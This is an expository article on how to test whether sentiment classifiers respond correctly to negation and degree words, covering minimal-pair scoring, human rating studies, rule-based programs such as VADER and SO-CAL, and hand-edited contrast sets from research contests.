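# Testing whether sentiment classifiers respond to negation, intensifiers and reducers

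## Sentiment classifiers, modifying words and minimal pairs

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of feeling or attitude in text. It became a research field around the turn of the century, with work on customer reviews. As Mohammad explains in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the term most often refers to the narrower task of deciding whether a piece of writing is positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it to follow what customers write about them, and researchers have applied it to tweets and novels.

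A sentiment classifier is a model that takes in a text and outputs a sentiment label, usually with a probability for each possible label. Its output should change when a writer puts "not", "very" or "slightly" in front of "good", because these words change the meaning. The usual measure of a classifier's quality barely reflects whether this happens, so testing for it takes some care.

### From a sentence to a probability

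For a concrete case, take the one in Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a course page from a company that hosts models and datasets. The input is the sentence "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." The program first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a number. The network then computes one raw score per label, here −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

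p(positive) = e^1.6123 / (e^1.6123 + e^−1.5607) ≈ 0.9598

The negative label gets the remaining 0.0402, so the classifier outputs "positive".

A score of 0.96 is closer to a degree of confidence that "positive" is the right label than to a measure of how pleased the writer is. A classifier trained on only two labels was not trained to distinguish "good" from "very good", so its probability won't necessarily rise with the writer's enthusiasm. Tests of words like "very" rest on the assumption that it should, which a sceptic can fairly dispute. Tests of "not" need a weaker assumption, since "not good" normally calls for a different label.

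A classifier with two labels also cannot output "neutral". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) worked around this by counting a sentence as neutral when the model gave it a probability of being positive between one third and two thirds. The testers chose this convention, and the model was not trained to follow it.

The classifier in the course example was trained on SST-2, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. SST-2 is the two-label version of the 2013 Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The treebank's makers took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, split them with a parser into 215,154 distinct phrases, and had three people judge each phrase. SST-2 leaves out the neutral material and labels the rest 0 for negative or 1 for positive. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 entries for training,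 872 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,821 for the final test, whose labels are hidden.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) note in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* that SST-2's training entries are phrases, while its validation and test entries are sentences. One training entry, "hide new secretions from the parental units", is labelled negative. Much of the dataset's influence comes from *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark of nine English language tasks that includes SST-2 and scores it on accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly.

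### Negators, intensifiers and reducers

Three kinds of small words matter here, and "modifier" will serve as the common name for them.

A negator, such as "not" or "never", denies what it applies to. A phrase such as "I don't think" can also negate words that come later in the sentence. Intensifiers and reducers are degree words. An intensifier, such as "very" or "extremely", strengthens the word it modifies, while a reducer, such as "slightly" or "somewhat", weakens it. Reducers are sometimes called downtoners or diminishers. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) mentions an older term for such words, "contextual valence shifters", where valence is how positive or negative a word is. That term also covers modal verbs such as "might" and "should", which fall outside the three groups used here.

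Modifiers have little sentiment of their own. "Not" affects a sentence only through the words it applies to, which linguists call its scope. In "The film is not long, and the acting is good", "good" is outside the scope of "not". Older systems often used a crude rule in which the scope ran from the negator to the next punctuation mark.

The borders between the groups are unclear. Mohammad lists "hardly" with the negation words and "barely" with the degree adverbs, though "hardly good" and "barely good" are close in meaning, and remarks that even linguists struggle to compile complete lists. "Quite" is harder to classify because "quite good" is warm praise to some readers and faint praise to others. If a test expects a particular change from such a word, its results will partly reflect the tester's own dialect, so safer tests use only words whose effect nobody disputes.

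### How accuracy can hide the failure

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. A classifier can do well on this measure and still handle modifiers badly.

One reason is that the relevant sentences are a minority. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, ran an automatic detector over several datasets and found negation in 16.0% of SST-2's entries, against 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English. They counted negation broadly, including "un-" and "-less" as well as "not" and "never". In SST-2's validation set, they found negation in 263 of the 872 items (30%). This share is higher than in the dataset as a whole, probably because whole sentences have more room for a negation than the phrases that make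 up the training data.

The other reason is that the rest of the sentence often reveals the label. Hossain and colleagues read the 263 items and found that 63% of the negations could be removed without changing the correct label. One such item, which contains the phrase "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" and the word "exhausting", would still be negative without the "un-". By contrast, the label of "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" depends entirely on the "not".

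If negation decides the label in 37% of 263 items, it does so in about 97. Suppose a classifier gave every validation sentence the label it would have without the negation, and made no other mistakes. It would get those 97 wrong and the other 775 right, for an accuracy of about 89%. Anyone who saw only that figure would take the classifier for a decent model with some scattered errors, even though it ignored negation entirely.

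Failures on intensifiers and reducers are even harder to detect from accuracy. "Good", "very good" and "slightly good" would normally all have the label "positive", so a classifier that ignored every "very" would lose almost no accuracy on a dataset with two labels, however many sentences contained the word.

Held-out text also shares the patterns of the training text. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about evaluation in general, and add that a single overall score gives little help in finding where a model fails. Suppose that "not" appeared mostly in unfavourable reviews. A classifier could then gain accuracy on both the training and held-out reviews by treating "not" as a mildly negative word, like "boring".

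### Minimal pairs and three ways to score them

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The food is good" and "The food is not good", or "The staff were friendly" and "The staff were extremely friendly". Because only the modifier differs, any change in the classifier's output is its response to that word, whether or not either output is correct. Running such pairs is a form of behavioural testing, which checks a model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside the model. *Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList, the best-known suite of behavioural tests, which fills sentence templates from word lists and sorts its checks into minimum functionality, invariance and directional tests.

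In each pair, a is the plain sentence and b is the modified sentence. n is the number of pairs, p is the probability that the classifier gives to the positive label, and # means "the number of".

**Pair accuracy** records whether both answers are right:

pair accuracy = #(pairs where the labels for a and b are both correct) / n

Requiring a classifier to label both sentences in a pair correctly is a stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. On pairs whose correct labels differ, a classifier that labels every sentence positive gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

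**Reaction rate** records whether the output moved at all:

reaction rate = #(pairs where |p(b) − p(a)| > ε) / n

Here ε is a small threshold, such as 0.01, below which the tester ignores changes in the probability. If a system returns only labels, the tester counts the pairs in which the label changed.

**Direction rate** records whether the output moved the expected way:

direction rate = #(pairs where s × (p(b) − p(a)) > ε) / n

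The sign s is +1 when the modifier should make the sentence more positive and −1 when it should make it less positive. "Not good" has s = −1 and "not bad" has s = +1. An intensifier has the same sign as the sentiment of the word it strengthens (+1 for "very good", −1 for "very bad"), and a reducer has the opposite sign.

The following example and its numbers are invented. The classifier has two labels and outputs "positive" when p is above 0.5.

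| Pair (a / b) | p(a) → p(b) | Correct labels | Expected movement | Both right | Moved | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is good / The food is not good | 0.97 → 0.71 | positive, negative | down | no | yes | yes |
| The staff were helpful / The staff were never helpful | 0.94 → 0.58 | positive, negative | down | no | yes | yes |
| The room is dirty / The room is not dirty | 0.06 → 0.02 | negative, positive | up | no | yes | no |
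| The film is dull / The film is slightly dull | 0.03 → 0.03 | negative, negative | up | yes | no | no |

Pair accuracy is 1/4, reaction rate is 3/4 and direction rate is 2/4. Ordinary accuracy over the eight separate sentences is higher, at 5/8, because the classifier gets every plain sentence right. The output changed on every pair except the one where both answers were correct.

The best score to use depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who relies on the labels needs pair accuracy and, on the invented numbers, should not use this classifier for text with negation. The other two scores are better for testing whether "not" has any effect inside the model. In the first two rows, "not" shifts the probability in the right direction but too little to cross 0.5, which is a different fault from having no effect.

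The measures also differ in how much the tester must decide beforehand. Pair accuracy requires a correct label for every sentence, and people can disagree about labels. A reader might well call "The room is not dirty" neutral. Direction rate requires only agreement that this sentence is less negative than "The room is dirty", and reaction rate requires no judgement about the sentences at all. Reaction rate is therefore the easiest of the three to use but the least informative, because a classifier whose output always moves the wrong way still gets a perfect score.

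Direction rate can miss the effect of a modifying word when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. In the course example, the two raw scores lay 3.17 apart, which gave a probability of 0.96. Doubling that gap would raise the probability only to 0.998. An intensifier could therefore change the raw scores a lot but the probability very little, and if a sentence already stands at 0.995, its probability cannot rise enough to meet a threshold of 0.01. Testers who can see the raw scores can compare those instead, but commercial services often return only the final figures.

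The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of measure. If every pair in the test starts from a positive word, such as "good" or "helpful", the classifier that treats "not" as a negative word can score 100% on all three measures without having learned how negation works. Pairs like the one about the dirty room reveal the problem, because the negator should raise the probability of positive sentiment but this classifier lowers it.

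## How negators, intensifiers and reducers change people's ratings

A test of a sentiment classifier needs an expected answer, and for words like "not" and "very" that answer has to come from how people understand them. Few readers would dispute that "not good" is worse than "good", but it is less obvious how much worse, or whether "not bad" is praise.

The most detailed evidence is a lexicon of 3,207 terms, each with a sentiment score, that Kiritchenko and Mohammad built from people's judgments. Of these terms, 1,621 are single positive and negative words that go back to the psychologist Charles Osgood's work on word meaning in the 1950s. The other 1,586 are common phrases that put one or more negators, modal verbs or degree adverbs in front of such a word, for example "did not harm" and "would be very easy". The phrases use 64 different modifiers, some of them several words long, and each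 modifier appears in several phrases.

Raters scored "easy" and "never easy" by the same method, so the difference between the two scores shows how "never" affects people's ratings, just as a minimal pair shows how a classifier reacts to it.

### Scores from comparisons

Asking people to give each word a number works badly. One rater's 0.8 may be another's 0.7, many raters use only part of the scale, and it is hard to stay consistent over a long list. Kiritchenko and Mohammad instead used best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. If the terms are A, B, C and D, and the rater picks A as most positive and D as most negative, those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

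The score of a term t then comes from simple counting:

score(t) = (#(t picked as most positive) − #(t picked as most negative)) / #(judgements that included t)

Scores run from −1 to 1. In an invented example, a term that raters picked as most positive in 48 of 80 judgements and as most negative in 4 would score (48 − 4) / 80 = 0.55.

The researchers made 6,414 sets of four terms and collected ten answers to each, so a typical term was in about 80 judgements. They threw out the answers of anyone who got fewer than 70% of the check questions right. To see whether the scores were stable, they randomly split the ten answers to each question into two halves and ranked all the terms using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order.

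They also estimated the smallest difference in score that people notice. Raters agreed on which of two terms was more positive reliably more often than chance only when their scores differed by at least 0.069. If a modifier changes a word's score by less than that, a tester has no good reason to require a classifier to respond to it.

A score of 0 means that raters picked a term as most positive exactly as often as most negative when comparing it with other terms on this list. They might not call the term neutral, so the score alone doesn't justify a neutral label. Raters also saw each phrase on its own, without a surrounding sentence.

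### How far each kind of word moves the score

Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a word as positive if it scored 0.3 or more and as negative if it scored −0.3 or less. The last two columns below show how many phrases' scores changed by at least 0.069, the noticeable difference.

| Added expression | Word it modifies | Phrases | Average change | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negator | positive | 265 | −0.926 | 1 | 264 |
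| Negator | negative | 71 | +0.791 | 71 | 0 |
| Modal verb | positive | 258 | −0.317 | 9 | 231 |
| Modal verb | negative | 72 | +0.238 | 54 | 8 |
| Degree adverb | positive | 435 | 0.201 (size only) | 106 | 212 |
| Degree adverb | negative | 163 | 0.166 (size only) | 42 | 68 |

Negators almost always moved the score in the expected direction. The one exception was "never better", which people use to mean "excellent". There is less evidence for negative words, which appeared in about a quarter as many phrases as positive words, and only 14 of those phrases used plain "not".

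The size of the change depended on the negator. "Will not be" lowered the ratings of positive words by 1.066 on average, "not" by 0.959, "may not" by 0.758 and "never" by 0.650. Some of these averages come from few phrases (nine for "will not be", seven for "never"), so their exact order is uncertain.

Modal verbs moved the ratings of both positive and negative words towards the middle. "Can" lowered a positive word's rating by only 0.208, while "would have been" lowered it by 0.491, presumably because "would have been good" suggests that something went wrong. Modals are not among the words under test here, but they can spoil a minimal pair. For example, "The food would not be good" differs from "The food is good" by a modal as well as a negator.

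Degree adverbs had much smaller effects. The table gives their effects as absolute values because these adverbs moved scores in both directions, partly because the group includes both intensifiers and reducers. Scores changed by less than people notice for 117 of the 435 phrases with a positive word and 53 of the 163 with a negative word. Some of these changes may be small because a word that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise.

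The same adverb could also raise one word's rating and lower another's. "Certainly" raised "important" by about 0.21 and lowered "hope" by about 0.31, perhaps because people say "I certainly hope so" when they are in doubt. "Highly" was the only intensifier that consistently raised the ratings of positive words by a noticeable amount, though "extremely" and "very very" made negative words clearly more negative. "Fairly" and "relatively" consistently weakened positive words. "Less" lowered their ratings by 0.835, nearly as much as a negator does.

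### Two simple rules for negation

Programmers have usually handled negation with one of two rules. The reversal rule changes the sign of the word's score:

score(not w) = −score(w)

The shift rule moves the score towards the other side by a fixed amount b:

score(not w) = score(w) − sign(score(w)) × b

Here sign is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one.

Raters scored "good" at 0.556 and "never good" at −0.542. Reversal predicts −0.556 for the negated word. A fair choice of b for the shift rule is the average drop in the ratings, 0.926, which gives 0.556 − 0.926 = −0.370. Reversal is therefore very accurate for "good", but it is much less accurate for two other words with nearly the same score.

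| Word | Score alone | Reversal | Shift, b = 0.926 | Raters' score after "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.370 | −0.542 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.328 | −0.112 |
| better | 0.486 | −0.486 | −0.440 | 0.666 |

The three words' scores lie within 0.112 of each other, so any rule that uses only a word's score must predict similar scores for their negations. But the raters' scores for the negated phrases span 1.2 points. Changing b would not fix this, because it moves all three predictions by the same amount.

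"Never" is an unusual negator, and "never better" is close to an idiom, so this example is a harder test of the rules than most. But the ratings as a whole don't fit either rule. Under reversal, a word at 0.9 should move by 1.8 and a word at 0.3 by only 0.6, while under the shift rule both should move by the same amount, b. Strong words did move further than weak ones, contrary to the shift rule, but they moved much less than reversal predicts. Positive words also moved further than negative words, so no single value of b fits both. Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that programs would do better to learn the effects of modifiers from data than to follow fixed rules.

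### How rule-based programs encode modifiers

Some sentiment programs use a word list instead of training, so they need an explicit rule for every modifier. Strohm and Klinger (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, describe an early scheme in which every positive word scored +2. An intensifier raised the score to +3, a reducer cut it to +1 and a negator changed it to −2.

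Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, objected that adding and subtracting a fixed amount treats every intensifier alike, though "extraordinarily" is much stronger than "rather". They also thought that a strong word should gain more from an intensifier than a weak one. Their program, SO-CAL, has a dictionary in which people gave each word a value from −5 to +5. Each degree word has a percentage, such as −50% for "slightly", −30% for "somewhat", +15% for "really" and +25% for "very". For negation, SO-CAL uses the shift rule with b = 4. "Good" has the value 3, so the phrases come out as follows:

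very good = 3 × 1.25 = 3.75

slightly good = 3 × 0.50 = 1.5

not good = 3 − 4 = −1

not very good = 3.75 − 4 = −0.25

Taboada and colleagues rejected reversing the sign of a negated word's score because it would give "not excellent" a value of −5, the same as "atrocious". Under the shift rule, "not excellent" gets 5 − 4 = 1, which is mild praise, and "not good" becomes mild criticism.

VADER, a program for social media text, takes its numbers from people's ratings. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten raters score each word from −4 to +4, and "good" scored 1.9. To measure the effect of degree words, they took 30 tweets and wrote controlled variants of each, in effect minimal pairs, such as "Another good phone interview" with and without "extremely" before "good". Thirty raters then scored the variants along with 800 ordinary tweets. A degree word changed the strength of the rating by 0.293 on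 average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.227 to 0.360.

The version of VADER in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, shows how the program uses that figure. According to Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the program strengthens a word by 0.293 for an intensifier directly in front of it, weakens it by 0.293 for a reducer, and multiplies the result by −0.74 for a negator. It then squeezes the total x into the range from −1 to 1:

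final score = x / √(x² + 15)

For "slightly good", x = 1.9 − 0.293 = 1.607, and the final score is 1.607 / √(1.607² + 15) ≈ 0.383. NLTK's *Sample usage for sentiment* lists the same score for "The book was kind of good", since "kind of" is also on the list of reducers.

| Phrase | SO-CAL | VADER, x | VADER, final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3 | 1.9 | 0.440 |
| very good | 3.75 | 2.193 | 0.493 |
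| slightly good | 1.5 | 1.607 | 0.383 |
| not good | −1 | −1.406 | −0.341 |
| not very good | −0.25 | −1.623 | −0.386 |

SO-CAL and VADER agree on the sign of every phrase here, but SO-CAL scores "not very good" as milder than "not good", while VADER scores it as harsher. People's ratings don't support either difference, since in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's lexicon "not very" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.961 on average and "not" by 0.959, although these averages come from different sets of phrases.

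When a strongly negative word is negated, SO-CAL and VADER can give scores with opposite signs. SO-CAL scores "not horrid" at −5 + 4 = −1. VADER scores "At least it isn't a horrible book" at 0.431, almost the same as "The book was good" at 0.440. Hutto and Gilbert count scores of 0.05 or more as positive, so VADER would label both sentences positive.

VADER also subtracts the same 0.293 for "less" as for "slightly", though raters treated "less" almost as a negator. It lists "hardly" as a reducer too, so "hardly good" gets the same positive score as "slightly good". It checks only the three words before a sentiment word for a negator, so it misses the "isn't" in "The food here isn't really all that great", which is Hutto and Gilbert's own example of a negated sentence.

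These programs are useful for seeing what follows from a rule, but they would be a poor source of expected answers for testing another classifier.

### Why "not bad" is hard to label

Fraenkel and Schul (2008) point out that people process negations more slowly and with more errors than plain statements. This raises the question of why speakers use negations when an opposite word is available, such as "not bad" instead of "good".

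A speaker who says "not bad" may mean something between "bad" and "good". The two words are opposites with a middle ground, so ruling out "bad" leaves both "average" and "good" open. The speaker may also be using understatement, as when a strict teacher says "not bad" as high praise.

Linguists call it negative strengthening when a listener takes "not happy" to mean "unhappy", which is more than the words strictly state. Mazzarella and Gotzner (2021), in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*, explain that listeners readily take "The professor is not happy with the essay" to mean that the professor is unhappy, but are less likely to take "not unhappy" to mean "happy".

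The classical explanation is politeness. Criticism can offend, so speakers soften it, and listeners who know this infer the harsher meaning. Praise seldom needs softening, so listeners have less reason to read more into "not unhappy". The theory also accounts for some exceptions. For example, if a woman's competitor is listening, a speaker may say "She's not bad" to avoid praising her openly, but mean that she is very good.

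Mazzarella and Gotzner tested this explanation in two experiments and found that the risk of giving offence did not account for the imbalance, which depended on whether the adjective was positive or negative. Of the earlier experiments they review, one found the imbalance only where people expected things to turn out well, and another found none. The results evidently depend on context and on how the experimenter asks the question.

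People rarely interpret a negated word as its full opposite. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked 78 people to place short phrases such as "really really good" and "not bad" on a ten-point scale between two opposites, using six pairs that included bad and good, and slow and fast. When people read a negated phrase, they first moved the mouse cursor towards the adjective itself and later towards its opposite. On average, they stopped short of where they placed the opposite word. Ratings of negated phrases also varied more than ratings of plain ones.

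Participants in that experiment received feedback on their answers, which could have trained them to respond in a certain way. Zuanazzi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 55 new people, gave them no feedback on their interpretations, and found the same pattern.

The lexicon scores fit with this. "Did not harm" scored 0.194, which is above zero but below the 0.3 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad required for a word to count as positive. Mohammad writes in his survey that the boundary between neutral and positive is fuzzy, and negated negative words often score close to it. CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral" for sentences with negated negative words, while SynthEval, a later suite that uses language models to write the tests, expects "positive".

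### Labels that depend on knowledge of the world

In some sentences, the modifier doesn't determine the sentiment. *Pragmatic Perspective on Assessing Implicit Meaning Interpretation in Sentiment Analysis Models* (Mustafin, 2025) tested such sentences on four sentiment models, including the DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2. Twelve of the sentences used "is barely louder than" to compare two things. Calling a loudspeaker barely louder than a phone is a complaint, but calling a car engine barely louder than a fridge is praise.

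Mustafin intended four of the twelve sentences as positive, but the four models gave them 15 negative labels and one neutral label. On the five sentences intended as negative, 17 of the 20 labels were negative. The models would therefore look competent on a test that contained only complaints, but the positive sentences show that they gave much the same answer whatever was being compared.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of "barely", because it had no matching sentences without the word. Two of the models also labelled nearly all the sentences in a separate "is smaller than" set as negative, so they may tend to label comparisons in general as negative.

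A reader could dispute some of the expected answers too. Mustafin labelled "The fish is barely louder than a parrot" as negative, but it is hard to read as a complaint. Three of the twelve sentences had no intended label.

Another set of sentences described a pencil sharpener that took the tips off some number of pencils, with and without the word "only". One model labelled the sentences with "only" positive and those without it negative, while another did the opposite. Changing the number of tips from 1 to 100 had no clear effect on the labels, although whether the sharpener is any good depends on that number.

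Mustafin offers these cases as illustrations, not as measurements of the models, and none of them is a "not bad" sentence. They do show that a tester may need to know about fridges and loudspeakers, as well as English, to choose the expected label.

### What a test can safely expect

The safest expectation for negators is that "not" makes the classifier's output less positive before a clearly positive word and less negative before a clearly negative one. Tests should leave out set phrases like "never better". The ratings also support the label "negative" for phrases like "not good", but the support is weaker for "never easy", which scored only −0.112. The label is also doubtful for phrases like "not excellent", since something that is not excellent may still be good.

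For a negated negative word such as "not bad", a test that accepts only "positive" will count some defensible answers as errors. It is safer to accept both "positive" and "neutral", or to require only that the output is less negative than it is for "bad". A classifier that answers "neutral" whenever a sentence contains "not" would pass this looser test, but the tester can catch it by including "not good" sentences.

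Intensifiers and reducers need more care because many of them barely changed people's ratings. A tester can expect "highly" to strengthen a positive word, "extremely" to strengthen a negative one and "fairly" to weaken a positive one, but should expect little effect from "certainly". Words of medium strength are better for testing because their ratings can become stronger or weaker. A test should not fail a classifier for a tiny change in the wrong direction, since people often hear no difference.

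The ratings do not support a test that requires a change of a particular size, because the size varies with the negator and the word it applies to. Even an exact human figure could not be a target for a two-label classifier, since the classifier's probability mainly reflects confidence in the label.

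## Pairs edited by hand and errors collected from real reviews

After deciding how "not" or "hardly" should change a classifier's output, a tester needs sentences to try it on. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers built several sets of hard sentences from real text, mostly reviews. Some edited the reviews by hand, and others collected sentences that every classifier in a group had got wrong. The classifiers they tested are now out of date, but testers still use both methods.

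### The Build It Break It contest

At a workshop in 2016, Chris Dyer said he could construct an example to defeat any linguistically naive model, and most of the panel agreed. His remark led to a contest the next year in which "builders" supplied sentiment classifiers and "breakers" tried to fool them (Ettinger, Rao et al., 2017, *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*).

The organisers offered the builders non-neutral film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as training data. The breakers got 500 new review sentences and could also see the classifiers' predictions on a separate batch. A breaker had to pick a sentence, write a second version as close to it as possible, and label both versions positive or negative. The builders then ran their unchanged systems on all the pairs.

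A pair "broke" a system if the system got exactly one of the two sentences right. The edit could change the sentiment or leave it alone. The contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, gives the example of changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which might fool a system that treats "mad" as negative. It advises breakers to ask what they could conclude about a system that handled one version but not the other.

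When a pair's correct labels are opposite and the classifier has only two labels, the break rate is the share of edits that failed to change the predicted label, which is not the same as the error rate. If the classifier gives both sentences the same label, exactly one answer is right, and the pair counts as a break. If it gives them different labels, its answers are either both right or both wrong, and neither outcome counts as a break. A classifier that got every sentence wrong would therefore have a break rate of zero, and one that guessed at random would have a rate of 50%.

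Two of the six systems used short runs of words and made little use of how those runs fit together. Three were convolutional networks, which scan a sentence through a small window, and one was a Stanford network that combined words by following the sentence's grammatical structure. None had the general training on large amounts of text that became standard soon afterwards. Strawman, a word-sequence system that its builder had entered as a naive baseline, had the best average score on the breakers' sentences, an F1 of 0.528 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms).

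Of the four teams of breakers, the two that wrote their edits by hand, from Utrecht University and Ohio State University, scored 31.17 and 28.66. The other two generated their edits largely by machine and scored 19.28 and 7.48. The score multiplied the break rate by each system's ordinary accuracy, so breaking a more accurate system counted for more.

### Which edits fooled the systems

The Ohio State team wrote 99 pairs. *Breaking NLP*, by Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, lists some of their most effective edits, including the ones below. The last column shows how many of the six systems got the edited sentence wrong.

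| Type of edit | Original | Edited version | Systems wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negator removed | "has not quite brought it off" (negative) | "has quite brought it off" (positive) | 4 |
| Negative prefix | "remarkably convincing" (positive) | "remarkably unconvincing" (negative) | 4 |
| Negative prefix | "great big ball of entertainment" (positive) | "great big ball of anti-entertainment" (negative) | 4 |
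| Comparison | "made me laugh harder than any movie" (positive) | "made me laugh less than any movie" (negative) | 6 |
| "Too" and "enough" | "just too dumb to make the grade" (negative) | "just dumb enough to make the grade" (positive) | 5 |
| Quotation marks | "Russell is terrific" (positive) | the same, with "terrific" in quotation marks (negative) | 6 |

On average, the team's pairs broke a system 72.6% of the time, so the systems did worse than random guessing. Edits that relied on sarcasm or on what a reviewer pointedly leaves out had the highest break rate. "I think it's a film", edited from "I think it's a sweet film", broke five of the six systems. Edits that required world knowledge, such as knowing that bricks are heavy, had the lowest rate. The group that contained negation, comparison and prefixes fell in between.

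Twelve of the 99 pairs kept the same sentiment in both versions, and none of the twelve broke more than half of the systems. One turned "This is one of the worst movies of the year" into "This is not one of the worst movies of the year". The team labelled both sentences negative, and every system got both right. Mahler and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have left such pairs out, because a system could pass by detecting "worst" and ignoring "not".

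Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, whose Utrecht team won the breakers' contest, report in *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2017) that the most errors came from words that convey a judgement without being positive or negative themselves, such as "too", "enough", "hardly" and "barely". Most systems recognised a sentence calling the film *Munich* "more measured and classy" than Spielberg's action films as praise. When the team changed this to "hardly more measured and classy", only about half classified it as negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil point out that "a little more measured" could describe the same film without the criticism.

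Many systems also had trouble with both "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless" and its edited version, which adds "not" before both adjectives. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil labelled the edited version positive because they took the clause after "but" to carry the main point.

Some of the breakers' labels are doubtful. The Ohio State team labeled "should have been a family blockbuster" positive and "could have been a family blockbuster" negative, though many readers would take both as disappointment. The team also admitted that "has quite brought it off" sounds archaic to many speakers. Ettinger and colleagues found some of the labels questionable and some of the edits too large, and recommended that outside judges check the labels in future contests. Such checks matter because a wrong label on one half of a pair makes a correct pair of answers count as a break.

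Each type of edit is also tested on only a small number of pairs. Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests, partly because they did not know whether their pairs resembled hard cases that occur naturally. They found it difficult to write even 100 pairs from the sentences available, and two of the other teams produced only about half as many.

### Contrast sets for film reviews

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wanted edits that were fair to any model, whereas breakers were trying to make systems fail. For each of ten existing language datasets, researchers who knew the dataset well made small changes to its test items, usually to change the correct answer.

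An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In the formal definition, a contrast set for an item x is a sample of items x′ that lie within some small distance ε of x, together with their correct labels. Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two reviews, so in practice the experts decided what counted as a small change. The score is called contrast consistency:

contrast consistency = #(sets where the model gets the original and every edited version right) / #(sets)

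For sentiment, the team wrote one edited version of each of 488 film reviews from the IMDb test set, so contrast consistency is the same as pair accuracy here. They tested BERT, a network trained first on books and Wikipedia and then on reviews. It classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, and its contrast consistency was 77.8%.

Harder or clumsier reviews might explain a drop like that, so researchers who hadn't written the edits took the test on at least 100 reviews and their edited versions. They got 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews right, so the edits barely affected human accuracy.

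When BERT failed on a pair, it nearly always gave the same label to the review and its opposite, most often the label that was correct for the original. This can be worked out from its three figures. BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong, so its errors could affect at most 22.0% of the pairs, and its consistency could be no lower than 78.0%. It would be that low only if BERT never got both versions of a review wrong. The reported consistency is just below 78.0%, so one of the three figures must be very slightly off, but BERT can hardly ever have got both versions wrong.

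This does not mean that BERT failed on negation, because the edits changed many things at once. In one negative review, the writer was "extremely tolerant" during the film and felt "quite sick" by the end. The editors changed these to "extremely amused" and "quite happy", keeping both degree words. A classifier that relied only on which adjectives are pleasant could classify both versions correctly.

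Another edit turned a positive review negative. "Greatest" became "most horrendous", "a beautiful artistic act" became "a less than beautiful artistic act", and one episode went from being "really the weakest part of the movie" to "not the weakest part". The added "not" makes that episode sound better and the rest of the film sound worse. If a classifier misclassified the edited review, a tester could not tell which change caused the error.

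Gardner and colleagues recommend that editors record which feature each edit targets, so that others can score each type separately. They did this for some of the other datasets. On a dataset about the order of events in time, the model got 66.5% of the items right when the edit changed the order of mention and 60.0% when it changed a word like "before". Labeling the IMDb edits the same way would give a separate score for negation.

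The team also kept models out of the editing process. If editors see a model's answers while editing, their test set will become skewed towards that model's particular weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of this in a small set of experiments, where test items that people wrote against one model tended to be harder for that model than for others. Breakers in the 2017 contest had seen predictions from the models they targeted, but only on other sentences.

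Three people needed about 70 hours to write and check edits for 588 reviews (the 488 test reviews and another 100), or roughly seven minutes per review. Paid crowd workers had already rewritten the same reviews for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), with instructions to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. For 60 reviews, the researchers in charge rejected every version the workers submitted.

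*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a test suite for large language models, includes the IMDb contrast set and links tests of this kind to the EU's AI Act. Others have made new sets of sentiment-flipping edits. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), mid-sized and open language models did significantly worse on such edits.

### Sentences that four classifiers all got wrong

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected unedited sentences that classifiers had mislabeled, to find out which features of real sentences still caused errors.

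They used six English datasets that covered news, hotel, film and product reviews, tweets and other short posts. On each one, they trained four classifiers: BERT, two other neural networks, and a simple model that looks only at which words occur. They then collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four classifiers got wrong. When they read these sentences, they found that 277, about a quarter, had an incorrect label in the original dataset. They removed these and kept the other 836, which were 11.7% of all test sentences.

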